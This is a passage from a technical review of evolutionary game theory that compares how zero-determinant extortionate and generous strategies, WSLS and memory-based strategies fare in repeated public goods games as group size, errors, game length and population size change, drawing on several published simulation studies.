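Since both derivations start from the same enforced relations, their agreement checks the algebra more than it adds evidence. The adaptive dynamics consider only mutants with ZD strategies close to the residents' own, but they also show the direction of change. Populations with intermediate baselines move away from them, and those with slopes below the threshold become extortionate even if they start out partly cooperative. Chen and colleagues conclude that generosity is harder to evolve in larger groups because the range of weights that leads to it is smaller. The upper end of that range is 1 in a group of three, 1/2 in a group of four and 1/6 in a group of eight.

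The weight stays constant here because this method follows only changes that selection favours. In a finite population, mutants with a different weight and the same baseline are neutral, so the weight can drift. A population of four-player extortioners with a slope of 0.5 resists an ALLC mutant, but milder extortioners could replace the residents by chance. If the slope drifted above 2/3, an ALLC mutant would earn more than zero and selection would favour it.

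## Why stability is harder to establish in groups

The lone-mutant theorem assumes an endless game without errors. If all residents use the same ZD strategy, it gives the exact conditions under which no single mutant can gain, whatever strategy the mutant uses. It is much less informative about several mutants in the same group, or about residents whose strategies are not ZD. All of these limitations also apply to pairs, but most become more serious as the group grows.

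### Groups with several mutants

In a group of four, a mutant's average payoff depends on how often zero, one, two or three of its co-players are also mutants. If mutants make up a share ε of a large population and groups form at random, a mutant's three co-players are all residents with probability (1 − ε)³ and all mutants with probability ε³.

When both types use ZD strategies, two equations give the payoffs for each kind of group. Take r = 2 and c = 1, and let the residents be extortioners with a slope of 0.5, which is harsh enough to resist any lone mutant in a group of four. Let the mutants be generous players with a slope of 0.8. In a group with two of each, write x for an extortioner's payoff and y for a generous player's. The relations that they enforce are:

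- for an extortioner, (x + 2y)/3 = 0.5x
- for a generous player, (2x + y)/3 = 0.8y + 0.2

The first equation gives y = x/4, and the second then gives x = 0.36 and y = 0.09. The table shows the payoffs for every composition, for both generous and ALLC mutants.

| Mutants among the three co-players | Generous mutant earns | Extortioner earns | ALLC mutant earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
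| 0 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Each row compares a mutant and an extortioner who have the same co-players. An ALLC mutant earns less than an extortioner in every row, so ALLC cannot spread among these extortioners no matter how common it becomes. A generous mutant earns less than an extortioner when at most one co-player is also a generous mutant, and more when two or three are. An extortioner earns 1.33 with three ALLC players but only 0.75 with three generous players, because generous players contribute less when they face an extortioner. A generous player in the extortioner's place would earn 1.

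When we weight the rows by how often they occur, generous mutants earn less than extortioners when they make up less than about 47 percent of the population, and more above that. Extortion and generosity are therefore both stable in this example, and which one takes over depends on the starting mix. Testing a single mutant can establish that both are stable, but it can't locate this threshold.

In a two-player game, the mutant's advantage changes linearly with its share of the population, so it crosses zero at most once. In a group of n players, the advantage is a polynomial of degree n − 1 and can cross zero up to n − 1 times. In general, then, the payoffs of very rare and very common mutants do not determine whether the mutant has an advantage at intermediate shares, although the generous mutant's advantage crosses zero only once.

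Finite populations can cross such a boundary by chance. Under weak selection in a large population, a mutant's chance of taking over depends on the payoff differences in all four rows, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. For pairs the weights are 2 and 1, which gives the one-third rule we used earlier. The weighted sum for the generous mutant is −0.17, so it is less likely than a neutral mutant to replace the extortioners.

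The outcome is different for pTFT. A lone pTFT player ties with extortioners, and the tie extends to every group that contains both types because only payoffs of zero satisfy both strategies' relations. In groups of four, the first three steps of the ESS comparison are therefore ties. The last step favours pTFT because four pTFT players who begin by contributing earn 1 each. The same argument works for every group size.

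The advantage of pTFT in this example is ε³, where ε is its share of the population. This is 0.001 when pTFT makes up a tenth of the population and 0.125 when it makes up half. The advantage is positive at every share, so under weak selection a pTFT mutant has a better than neutral chance of taking over a large population. These extortioners are therefore not robust by the standard Stewart and Plotkin applied to pairs. In groups of ten, the advantage when pTFT makes up half the population would be only about 0.002, because a pTFT player does better only when all nine co-players also use pTFT.

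### How fast the number of strategies grows

In a group of n players, a memory-one strategy is defined by 2n probabilities of contributing if it depends only on the player's own last move and how many co-players contributed, and by 2ⁿ if it also depends on which co-players contributed.

| Group size | Probabilities in a strategy | Pure strategies | Pure strategies if players distinguish co-players |
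|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

ZD strategies have three parameters regardless of group size. To be ZD, a strategy that depends only on the number of contributors must satisfy one exact condition in a pair, three in a group of three, and 17 in a group of ten. Results about competition among ZD strategies, such as those from adaptive dynamics, therefore cover a smaller part of the possible strategies as groups grow.

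The size of the strategy space does not matter when we test ZD residents against lone mutants, because the theorem covers all mutants at once. Other memory-one residents take more work, but the mutant still faces only 2n situations, defined by its own last move and the number of co-players who contributed. Standard methods for such decision problems can find its best reply without trying all the million or so pure strategies in a group of ten.

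It is much harder to tell which residents are stable and which mutants do well together in groups than in the two-player game. A simulation that draws mutants at random can easily miss a successful one.

### Calculating payoffs in large groups

To calculate payoffs for strategies that are not ZD, we usually have to follow the game from round to round. A group of 10 has 1,024 possible outcomes in each round, so the table of probabilities for moving between outcomes has about a million entries. A group of 20 has more than a million possible outcomes in each round. An evolutionary simulation has to repeat the calculation for every new mutant and every mix of residents and mutants.

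Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games*, reduced this work by merging outcomes that make no difference to any player's payoff or next move. They assumed that mutations are rare, so that a population contains at most two strategies at a time. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose one player whose payoff is to be calculated, and sort the n − 1 co-players by strategy. Suppose that k of them use the first strategy.
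2. Record only whether the chosen player contributed, how many of the k co-players contributed, and how many of the remaining n − 1 − k did. This leaves 2(k + 1)(n − k) states.
3. Calculate the probability of moving from each state to every other. The number of contributors in each set of co-players can change because some contributors stop and some defectors start, so the calculation adds up all the combinations that lead to the same new number.

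In a group of five with two co-players of each type, for example, four different outcomes have exactly one contributor of each type. The method treats these four as one state, and merging all such outcomes reduces the total from 32 states to 18. A group of ten needs at most 60 states instead of 1,024. Chen and colleagues proved that the merged calculation gives the same payoffs as the full one. Their simulations of ten-player games took seven hours, whereas the traditional method would have needed at least two weeks.

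The saving depends on players caring only about how many co-players contributed. It also shrinks with more strategies, because the number of states grows roughly as nᵐ for m strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) applies the same idea to games in which players can also opt out, by counting how many players of each type contribute, defect and stay out.

State clustering makes it practical to study evolution in larger groups, but it gives payoffs only for strategies the researcher has already chosen, so it cannot show that no other mutant would do better.

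### Cooperative equilibria outside the ZD class

The lone-mutant theorem does not cover WSLS residents, because WSLS does not enforce a linear relation between payoffs. We can still work out when pure memory-one strategies such as WSLS sustain cooperation. Suppose all residents begin by contributing and one deviator joins them. The residents use the same pure strategy and see the same number of contributors, so they always move together. Only four entries of their strategy ever come into use, and each must meet a condition:

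1. After a round in which everyone contributed, residents contribute.
2. After a round in which they contributed and one co-player did not, they defect. Otherwise, the deviator could defect forever without consequences.
3. If they contribute after a round in which they defected and one co-player contributed, the deviator can alternate between defecting while they contribute and contributing while they defect. This averages (rc − c)/2, half the payoff from full cooperation, so it never pays in a public goods game.
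4. If they contribute after a round in which everyone defected, an ALLD deviator can exploit them as it exploits WSLS players, so r must be at least 2n/(n + 1).

For WSLS, the fourth condition is the Nash condition given earlier. The minimum r rises from 1.33 in a pair to 1.5 in a group of three and 1.82 in a group of ten, and approaches 2 in very large groups.

The other 2n − 4 entries can take any value. If r is at least 2n/(n + 1), a quarter of all pure memory-one strategies therefore sustain cooperation against lone deviators. In a group of ten, that is 262,144 strategies. For smaller r, the fourth condition rules out every strategy that contributes after everyone defects, so the share falls to one eighth.

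The test is simpler for strategies that sustain defection. Residents must defect after a round in which everyone defected and after one in which one co-player was the only contributor. A quarter of all pure memory-one strategies pass for every group size and every r. At r = 1.6, equal numbers of strategies sustain cooperation and defection in groups of up to four, but in larger groups twice as many sustain defection.

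The strategy of contributing only if all co-players contributed in the last round meets all four conditions for every r. Ueda (2023) showed in *Unexploitable Games and Unbeatable Strategies* that a player using it never earns less in the long run than any co-player. An extortioner's guarantee is weaker in this respect because it concerns only the co-players' average. Ueda classes the strategy as ZD under a broader definition because it makes the user's average payoff equal to the highest co-player payoff in each round, averaged over all rounds. It is not ZD in the sense used here when the group has three or more players.

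A group of these players cooperates fully until someone makes a mistake. If one player in a group of three defects by accident, the other two defect in the next round while the first contributes. Each player has then seen at least one co-player defect, so all three defect from the following round on.

### What a longer memory adds

Remembering more rounds lets players repair such mistakes without letting others exploit them. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy called CAPRI-n that cooperates fully with its own kind when errors are rare, and never lets a co-player earn more than its user in the long run. They call a strategy with both properties a friendly rival. Its name comes from its five rules:

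- **Cooperate** if everyone contributed in the last round.
- **Accept** punishment by contributing, if you have defected at least as often as every co-player since the last round of full cooperation.
- **Punish** by defecting, if you have defected less often than some co-player since then.
- **Recover** by contributing, if no round of full cooperation remains in memory but all players except one contributed in the last round.
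- **In** all other cases, defect.

The first three rules apply only if the players' defection counts over the remembered rounds differ by less than n. If one of three players defects by accident, that player contributes in the next round while the other two defect. All three have then defected once, and they all contribute again in the following round.

CAPRI-n uses the last 2n − 1 rounds, so it needs five rounds of memory in a group of three and 19 in a group of ten. With this memory, it can correct any combination of up to n − 1 errors, including errors in every second round. Any friendly rival that copes with errors needs at least n rounds of memory. One reason that groups need more memory is that a player who sees one co-player defect against another cannot immediately tell whether the defection is punishment or an attack.

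Researchers had previously found friendly rivals for pairs and groups of three by checking strategies on a computer, but the number of strategies soon becomes too large to check. Three players who remember three rounds have 2⁵¹² pure strategies, about 10¹⁵⁴. Treating the two co-players as interchangeable still leaves about 10⁸⁶, which Murase and Baek compare to the estimated number of protons in the universe. Murase and Baek instead designed a strategy and then proved that it had the required properties.

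The proof that friendly rivals are Nash equilibria limits what a deviator can earn, much as the lone-mutant theorem does. Each resident earns at least as much as the deviator, and the whole group cannot earn more than it would under full cooperation. The deviator therefore cannot earn more than each player would under full cooperation. This holds for every r between 1 and n and for deviators with any length of memory.

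As with extortioners, the result for friendly rivals in groups covers only a lone deviator, not several mutants who help one another. In pairs, friendly rivals also have the stronger property that no mutant is more likely to replace them than a neutral mutant would be. Murase and Baek's evidence that CAPRI-n does well in populations that play in groups of three comes from simulations.

Even if such a strategy exists, evolution may not be likely to find it. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) counted friendly rivals among pure strategies for two players who make errors. They found none among strategies that remember one round, about 1,200 in ten million among those that remember two, and about four in ten million among those that remember three.

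In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) measured how common stable strategies are in groups. They treated a player who remembers m rounds as a memory-one player in a larger game. For each real player, they added m − 1 "shadow" players who repeat that player's earlier moves with a delay, so one round of the larger game contains everything the real players remember. They then calculated the share of strategies sustaining full cooperation that can resist every lone mutant that does not sustain it, and did the same for strategies that sustain defection.

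As groups grew, a smaller share of cooperative strategies and a larger share of defecting strategies passed this test. Harsher extortion made a defecting strategy more likely to pass, which agrees with the lone-mutant theorem. Stewart and Plotkin checked their calculations by drawing a million strategies of each type and testing them against 100,000 random mutants with the same memory.

Part of this effect arises because players are more tempted to defect in larger groups when r is fixed. Stewart and Plotkin attribute their result to this temptation, so unlike the lone-mutant theorem, their result does not isolate the effect of adding players.

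A longer memory made cooperative strategies more robust relative to defecting ones because it lets players punish rare deviations from the group's usual behavior. Punishing a rare defector is effective because the other players were cooperating and can stop, whereas players who already defect have little left with which to punish a rare contributor.

Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve in populations of ten players with r = 1.2. When the players met in pairs, memory lengthened and cooperation replaced defection. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. Longer memory gives a mutant no advantage against a robust resident strategy, but it spread in pairs because it helped mutants invade the non-robust residents that drift regularly introduced.

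Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, extended the ZD method to players who remember two rounds. These strategies enforce relations that include products of payoffs from successive rounds, as well as average payoffs. But they are far from covering the larger strategy space. In a two-player game, Ueda builds them from nine combinations of payoffs, while a memory-two strategy has 16 probabilities. By the same count, a four-player game has 25 combinations for 256 probabilities.

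Recent studies disagree about how much memory matters for evolution. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that long-memory strategies promote cooperation better than short-memory ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) identified two-player games in which evolution gets stuck when players remember one round but can escape when they remember two. But in the 2023 simulations by Murase and Baek, memory made little difference in well-mixed populations playing the two-player game. Population size and the benefit of cooperation mattered more.

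This disagreement has limited importance for extortioners, because a single mutant with a longer memory still cannot gain against a sufficiently harsh extortioner in a group. The theorem does not rule out such mutants doing well by recognising copies of themselves, as players with longer memories can in two-player games.

### Mistakes break the tie with defectors

The tie between extortioners and ALLD players disappears once players make mistakes. Suppose that in a group of four with r = 2, every player does the opposite of what they intended in one percent of rounds. If the extortioners with a slope of 0.5 ignore their own last move, they respond to one another's accidental contributions and end up contributing in 1.5 percent of rounds. A lone ALLD player contributes in only 1 percent. A lone player among these extortioners loses more by contributing than it gets back, so the ALLD player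 gains by contributing less.

The convergence factor φ had no effect on stability in the error-free game, but it matters a great deal when players make errors. Chen and colleagues found that errors affect the payoffs of a group of identical ZD players more when φ is small. An extortioner with a small φ is slow to change its behaviour, so one accidental contribution can lead to many more. The table compares the extortioners above with others that enforce the same slope but have a φ one tenth as large.

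| Extortioners in the population | Rounds in which they contribute | Extortioners earn among themselves | Lone ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| React quickly | 1.5% | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| React slowly | 11.7% | 0.117 | 0.153 |

In both cases, selection favours the defector, though only slightly when the extortioners react quickly. Errors raise extortioners' payoff against one another above the lowest possible, so they no longer exactly meet the theorem's condition for harsh strategies. A harsher extortioner has a similar advantage over these residents because it also contributes less. The slope could only drift in the error-free game, but with errors it tends to fall towards unconditional defection.

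In a pair, errors instead break the tie in the extortioners' favor. With r = 1.6, a slope of 0.5 and the same error rate, extortioners that ignore their own last move earn 0.017 among themselves, while a lone ALLD mutant earns 0.011. The mutant earns less because it cooperates less, and cooperating raises a player's payoff against a two-player extortioner.

### Games that end

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, so that it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) shows which payoff relations a single player can still enforce. The first move now matters. Generous players must start by contributing, while extortioners must start by defecting, since a defector could otherwise take advantage of their opening contribution. A player can no longer enforce exactly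 equal payoffs, so pTFT is no longer a ZD strategy.

Milder extortion requires a longer game. In a group of four with r = 2, Govaert and Cao's formula requires δ to be at least 0.33 for a slope of 0.5, and 0.78 for a slope of 0.8. These values correspond to games averaging 1.5 and 4.5 rounds. A generous strategy has the same minimum δ as an extortionate strategy with the same slope.

The threshold between stable extortion and stable generosity remains (n − 2)/(n − 1). Stable generosity needs a slope at or above this threshold, and therefore a longer game. With r = 2, δ must be at least 0.6 in a group of four and 0.88 in a group of ten for generosity to be stable. But extortioners can be a Nash equilibrium for any δ above zero if their slope is low enough. Short games therefore add to the advantage that harsh extortion already has in large groups.

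When the game can end, the loss from an opening contribution counts against pTFT players who appear among extortioners, as it does against Tit-for-Tat players among defectors. With δ = 0.9, or ten rounds on average, a lone pTFT player among extortioners with a slope of 0.5 earns −0.03 in a group of four with r = 2. pTFT earns more than these extortioners only once it makes up about 29 percent of the population, whereas in the endless game without errors it had an advantage at any share above zero.

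Unconditional defectors (ALLD) do not share this disadvantage, because extortioners who start by defecting never contribute unless someone else does first. The two strategies therefore tie exactly, however short the game is, and defectors can still replace extortioners by drift unless players make mistakes.

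## What simulations show as groups grow

A stability test checks whether a mutant can displace the one strategy a population already uses. A simulation of evolution also covers how the population came to use that strategy. Researchers let many mutants appear over time, let players copy those who earn more, and record how common each strategy is on average, which is called its abundance. A strategy can be abundant because it is hard to displace or because it easily displaces others.

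When mutations are rare, the population nearly always consists of one type. With two strategies A and B that are equally likely to appear as mutants, abundance then depends on two chances:

**time with A / time with B = chance that a lone A player takes over from B / chance that a lone B player takes over from A**

Suppose that in a population of 100, a single A mutant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over when everyone else plays B, and a single B mutant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over when everyone else plays A. Both are far below the 1 in 100 chance of a neutral mutant, so selection protects each strategy against the other. Yet the population spends ten times as long with B as with A.

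### Five strategies in groups of three to eight

Hilbe and colleagues (2015) simulated 100 players with r = 2 and c = 1. The players could use ALLD, ALLC, pTFT, an extortionate strategy or a generous one, the last two with a slope of 0.8. In each time step, one player compared payoffs with another and copied that player's strategy with a probability that rose with the other's payoff advantage. An advantage of 0.2 made copying 88 percent likely. About once in a thousand steps, a player switched to a random strategy. All runs began with defectors.

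| Strategies available | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD, generous | Defectors remain | Defectors remain |
| ALLD, extortionate, generous | Generous players take over | Defectors and extortioners |
| ALLD, pTFT, generous | Generous players take over | Defectors |
| All five | Cycles of cooperation and defection | Defectors and extortioners |

In groups of four, a rare generous player is at a disadvantage until extortioners become common. A lone generous player among three defectors contributes in 22 percent of rounds and earns −0.11. As in pairs, extortioners can replace defectors by drift. A lone generous player among three extortioners then earns 0.12, while extortioners in other groups earn zero. According to the payoff formulas, a generous player in a large population of defectors and extortioners earns more than the others once extortioners make up about 69 percent.

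pTFT players also enter by drift, and they make the next step easier. Hilbe and colleagues credit a group of pTFT players with half the payoff from full cooperation, but a single generous player brings such a group to full cooperation.

The next table uses the same formulas to show what happens to this route as groups grow.

| Group size | Lone defector among generous players, who earn 1 | Lone generous player among extortioners, who earn 0 |
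|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.11 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | −0.06 |

Both advantages change sign at a group size of six, the stability limit found earlier for a slope of 0.8.

The simulations closely match this prediction. Hilbe and colleagues averaged the abundance of each of the five strategies over ten million time steps for each group size from three to eight. They left out pairs because r = 2 would return a player's whole contribution and remove the dilemma. Generous players were the most common type in groups smaller than six, while defectors and extortioners were the most common in larger groups.

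The group-size limit of six depends on the chosen slope. The limit is (2 − s)/(1 − s), where s is the slope, so generous players would lose their stability above a group size of three with a slope of 0.5 and above eleven with a slope of 0.9. Hilbe and colleagues report that other slopes leave their main conclusions unchanged, but this can only be true of the direction of the change, not the group size at which it happens.

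Even where generous players were the most common on average, they did not remain so throughout. In groups of four with all five strategies available, ALLC players drifted into the generous population, defectors invaded, and the cycle repeated. The generous strategy's average frequency was high partly because it resisted defectors and partly because it kept returning after being displaced.

### All memory-one strategies

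A set of five strategies may leave out important competitors, such as WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which mutants could use any memory-one strategy, with all 2n probabilities drawn at random. The population again had 100 players, r was 2.4, and group sizes ranged from three to seven. The simulation followed ten million mutants, and each one either took over or died out before the next appeared.

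As in their two-player simulations, Hilbe and colleagues measured how much time the population spent near a strategy. Here, "near" means among the one percent of memory-one strategies closest to it. Without selection, the population would spend one percent of its time there.

The population spent more than 20 percent of its time near WSLS in groups of three and four, but only 12 percent in groups of seven. The generous strategy's share exceeded one percent only in small groups, while ALLD and the extortionate strategy became more common as groups grew. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and lower in larger ones.

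WSLS became less common in larger groups even though it was still an equilibrium. An r of 2.4 meets its Nash condition for every group size. But its advantage over a lone defector shrinks as groups grow. A defector among WSLS players earns 0.8 in a group of three and 1.03 in a group of seven, compared with the residents' 1.4.

Another likely reason is that WSLS players coordinate less well in larger groups. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived how often a group of WSLS players contributes when each player does the opposite of what they intended with probability ε:

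1. All players respond to the same outcome, so in every round they all intend to contribute or all intend to defect.
2. The round is unanimous if nobody errs or everybody does, which has probability q = (1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ.
3. The players intend to contribute after a unanimous round and to defect after any other. They therefore contribute at a rate of q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε.

With errors in five percent of moves, WSLS players contribute in 82 percent of rounds in a group of three and 68 percent in a group of seven. Hilbe and colleagues did not add errors to this simulation, but a randomly drawn strategy that resembles WSLS still departs from it in some rounds, which has much the same effect. Players contribute even less if they wait for several unanimous rounds in a row. At an error rate of one percent, WSLS players in a group of ten contribute in 90 percent of rounds, but in only 73 percent if they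 wait for three unanimous rounds.

Measuring time spent near a strategy has two drawbacks for comparing group sizes. First, "near" becomes looser as the number of probabilities grows. If closeness means straight-line distance, strategies at the edge of WSLS's neighbourhood differ from it by about 0.29 per probability in a group of three and 0.40 in a group of seven. Second, almost none of the strategies near an extortioner are ZD, so they don't enforce a fixed relation between payoffs. The rise of "extortion" in this simulation is therefore a rise in strategies that behave roughly like extortioners, and the lone-mutant theorem does not apply to them.

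### Testing extortioners against random mutants

Chen and colleagues tested generous and extortionate strategies one at a time, which separates the two sources of abundance. They set r to 0.75n, so a contributor always loses a quarter of each contribution, and included errors in 0.1 percent of moves. State clustering let them study groups of up to ten.

The test of resistance started with a population of N players who all used the strategy in question. Random memory-one mutants entered one after another until one took over, and resistance was the number of mutants this took. Without selection, the average would be N. The test of ability to invade used 100,000 random memory-one strategies and calculated the strategy's chance of taking over a population playing each one. Without selection, that chance would be 1/N.

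Generous players resisted more than N mutants in pairs and in groups of three and five, provided the population was not too small, but fewer than N in groups of ten. Extortioners became easier to replace as the population grew, but in groups of ten selection favoured them at every population size. The ability to invade followed a similar pattern. On both tests, harsher extortioners did better than milder ones, and generous strategies did better if they were less generous.

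Chen and colleagues describe their strategies by weights. In the table, these weights are converted to slopes so that they can be compared with the threshold (n − 2)/(n − 1).

| Group size | Weights tested | Slopes | Highest slope for stable extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 and 5 | 0.91 and 0.20 | none |
| 3 | 0.55 and 1 | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.275 and 0.3 | 0.91 and 0.83 | 0.75 |
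| 10 | 0.122 and 0.13 | 0.91 and 0.85 | 0.89 |

Six of the eight extortioners have slopes too high to be stable against a lone mutant. Of the other two, the harsher extortioner in groups of three has a slope exactly at the threshold, and the harsher one in groups of ten has a slope clearly below it. Stability against a lone mutant can't explain why selection also favoured the milder extortioner in groups of ten, whose slope of 0.91 is too high. Nor can it explain why a generous strategy with that slope did worse than a neutral strategy would, since the generous strategy is a Nash equilibrium in groups of ten.

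### Why a mutant that invades may not take over

Two simpler contests by Chen and colleagues suggest an explanation. In one, generous players competed only with ALLD players. The generous strategy had a slope of 0.91 at every group size, which makes it stable against a lone defector. Generous players became the more common type in populations of at least 3 for games in pairs, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, defectors eliminated them at every population size from 10 to 1,000.

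If we ignore rare errors, the relations that ZD players enforce determine the payoffs for every mix of generous players and defectors. In a group of ten, a lone defector earns 0.21 less than generous players earn among themselves. But when at least four of the nine co-players are defectors, a defector earns more than a generous player would in the same place. In a large population, selection therefore favours defectors once they reach 37 percent of the population.

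| Group size | Share at which defectors overtake generous players | Generous player's average lead over all possible shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 37% | −0.02 |

The last column determines which type is more common in a large population. In the copying process that Chen and colleagues used, the ratio of the time spent with each type depends on the payoff difference added up over every possible mix, from one defector to all but one. For a population of N players, this sum favours generosity only if

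N > n(rc − c)/D

where D is the last column multiplied by n, and must be positive. The minimum works out at 2.2 for pairs, 4.1 for groups of three and 11.5 for groups of five. Rounded up, these are the 3, 5 and 12 players in the simulations. For groups of ten, D is negative, so no population is large enough.

The second contest, between extortioners and ALLC players, has the same payoff differences with the roles reversed. An extortioner with a slope of 0.91 is unstable at every group size in the table, because a lone ALLC player earns more than zero. But as ALLC players become more common, extortioners have more of them to exploit. In a large population playing in groups of ten, ALLC players stop spreading at 37 percent, and the other 63 percent remain extortioners. In pairs, ALLC players would reach 98 percent. Chen and colleagues found that extortioners prevailed in populations of any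 size when groups were large, but only in very small populations when groups were small.

A strategy can therefore be open to invasion without being easy to replace. The lone-mutant theorem covers only invasion, while the resistance test counts complete takeovers. This probably also explains why the mild extortioner did well against random mutants in groups of ten, although most of those mutants were neither ALLC nor ALLD. Chen and colleagues give a similar reason in general terms, which is that extortioners can exploit more players at once in a large group.

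A strategy's abundance in a simulation is poor evidence of whether it is stable. In groups of ten with a slope of 0.91, extortioners prevail over unconditional cooperators although they are unstable, and generous players lose to unconditional defectors although they are stable.

### Keeping the private loss fixed

Hilbe and colleagues kept the multiplication factor r the same as groups grew, so the decline of cooperation might seem to follow from this choice. With r = 2, a contributor loses a third of each contribution in a group of three and three quarters in a group of eight.

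Pinheiro and colleagues avoided this by setting r to 0.85n, so that contributors lose 15 percent of their own contribution in a group of any size. For groups of two to ten players, they considered every pure strategy that responds only to the total number of contributors in the last round. The population had 100 players, games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players made errors in five percent of their moves.

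WSLS, also called All-or-None, prevailed at every group size. At least three quarters of the time, the population used a strategy that contributes after everyone has contributed, and at least three quarters of the time it used one that contributes after everyone has defected. Responses to rounds in which only some players contributed became less uniform in larger groups, where errors make such rounds more frequent. In groups of five, the responses to both kinds of unanimous round remained cooperative at error rates of up to about 20 percent.

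This shows that WSLS need not decline as groups grow, although it did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation. Even when WSLS succeeds, larger groups can still cooperate less than small ones. In an endless game with errors in five percent of moves, WSLS players contribute in 86 percent of rounds in a pair but only 59 percent in a group of ten, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula.

Chen and colleagues' results show that generous strategies do worse in larger groups even when the private loss is fixed. The change at a group size of six in the five-strategy simulation does not depend on r, since r does not appear in its formula. A higher r would change the size of the payoff differences but not their signs.

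Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Pinheiro and colleagues because the two teams studied different strategies. In groups of three or more, generous and extortionate players contribute with intermediate probabilities, so a set of pure strategies excludes them. WSLS can therefore sustain cooperation in large groups even though generous ZD strategies cannot.

Any comparison across group sizes also changes the players' incentives. Holding r/n at 0.85 keeps the private loss from contributing constant, but it raises each player's gain from full cooperation from 0.7 in a pair to 7.5 in a group of ten. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage of scale can sustain cooperation, but consider it unrealistic in many cases, such as the management of a shared resource. Holding r/n constant is the better assumption only if a real project becomes more productive as people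 join.

### Population size and mutation

Population size often has the opposite effect to group size. A 2025 preprint, *The evolution of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Public Goods Games*, found that extortioners can help cooperation develop in small populations but are highly vulnerable to invasion in large ones. When several strategies competed, evolution overwhelmingly favoured those that cooperate with one another.

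This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for small groups, where extortioners also became easier to replace as the population grew. The pattern cannot hold for all extortioners, because those with a slope below the threshold resist any lone contributor, whatever the population size. In groups of ten, Chen and colleagues found that selection favoured extortioners however large the population was.

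The preprint also found that a higher extortion factor can promote cooperation when extortioners interact with unconditional cooperators. Payoffs in a large, randomly mixed population imply the opposite, at least for pairs. With r = 1.6, a mixture of ALLC players and extortioners settles at five sixths ALLC when χ = 2, but at only 5 percent ALLC when χ = 100.

The mutation rate also matters. Hilbe and colleagues used 100 players and rare mutations, conditions under which cooperation often fails even in pairs. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* varied the conditions in a two-player game where cooperating cost 95 percent of the benefit to the partner. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.0001, but cooperated nearly all the time when it was between 0.005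 and 0.05.

More frequent mutation shortens periods of defection, because reciprocal strategies appear sooner and in greater numbers. In large populations it also maintains a variety of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC that lets defectors return. In a population of 100, however, more frequent mutation shortened periods of cooperation.

These results cover only pairs, but they suggest that simulations with small populations and rare mutations could understate how much larger groups cooperate. A larger population alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation, since generous players disappeared in Chen and colleagues' simulations of groups of ten, even in a population of 1,000. Those simulations also assumed rare mutations, so they do not show how a large population with more varied strategies would behave.

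## Extortioners who do not adapt, and populations that do not mix

The results so far describe one population in which anyone can meet anyone else and all players can change strategy. Under these conditions, extortion is less stable in pairs than in larger groups. Extortion often does better in pairs, however, when extortioners never change strategy or when they play only against members of another population. It then succeeds by changing how co-players behave, and one player has much more influence over a single partner than over each member of a large group.

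### A fixed extortioner with one adapting partner

The partner's incentive to cooperate, which undermines extortion in a single population, works in the extortioner's favour if the extortioner never changes strategy.

In the adaptive dynamics that Hilbe and colleagues derived for the two-player game, a large population of extortioners gradually becomes generous. The same payoff equations can describe a partner who adapts to an extortioner that stays as it is. If the extortioner has slope s and the partner uses a ZD strategy with baseline l′ and slope s′, the partner earns

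s(1 − s′)l′/(1 − ss′)

The partner gains by raising l′ and, once l′ is above zero, by lowering s′. With r = 1.6 and c = 1, a partner who starts as a defector and keeps making such small improvements ends up at ALLC. The next table shows what various fixed strategies earn once the partner has found its best reply.

| Fixed strategy | Partner's best reply | Fixed player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
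| ALLC | Always defect | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| ALLD | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | Always cooperate | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Extortion, χ = 10 | Always cooperate | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Extortion is the most profitable of these strategies, but only for a player who keeps using it. Once the partner always cooperates, an extortioner with χ = 2 could earn 0.80 by defecting, but only until the partner adapted again. Both would then earn zero.

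### A fixed player in a larger group

In their 2015 study of groups, Hilbe and colleagues tested whether refusing to adapt also benefits a player with several co-players. One player in each group kept a fixed strategy, while the others could switch among the same five strategies as in the single-population simulations. At each step, one of the adapting players tried a different strategy and was more likely to keep it if it gave a higher payoff. Each simulation ran for 100,000 steps, with r = 2 and c = 1.

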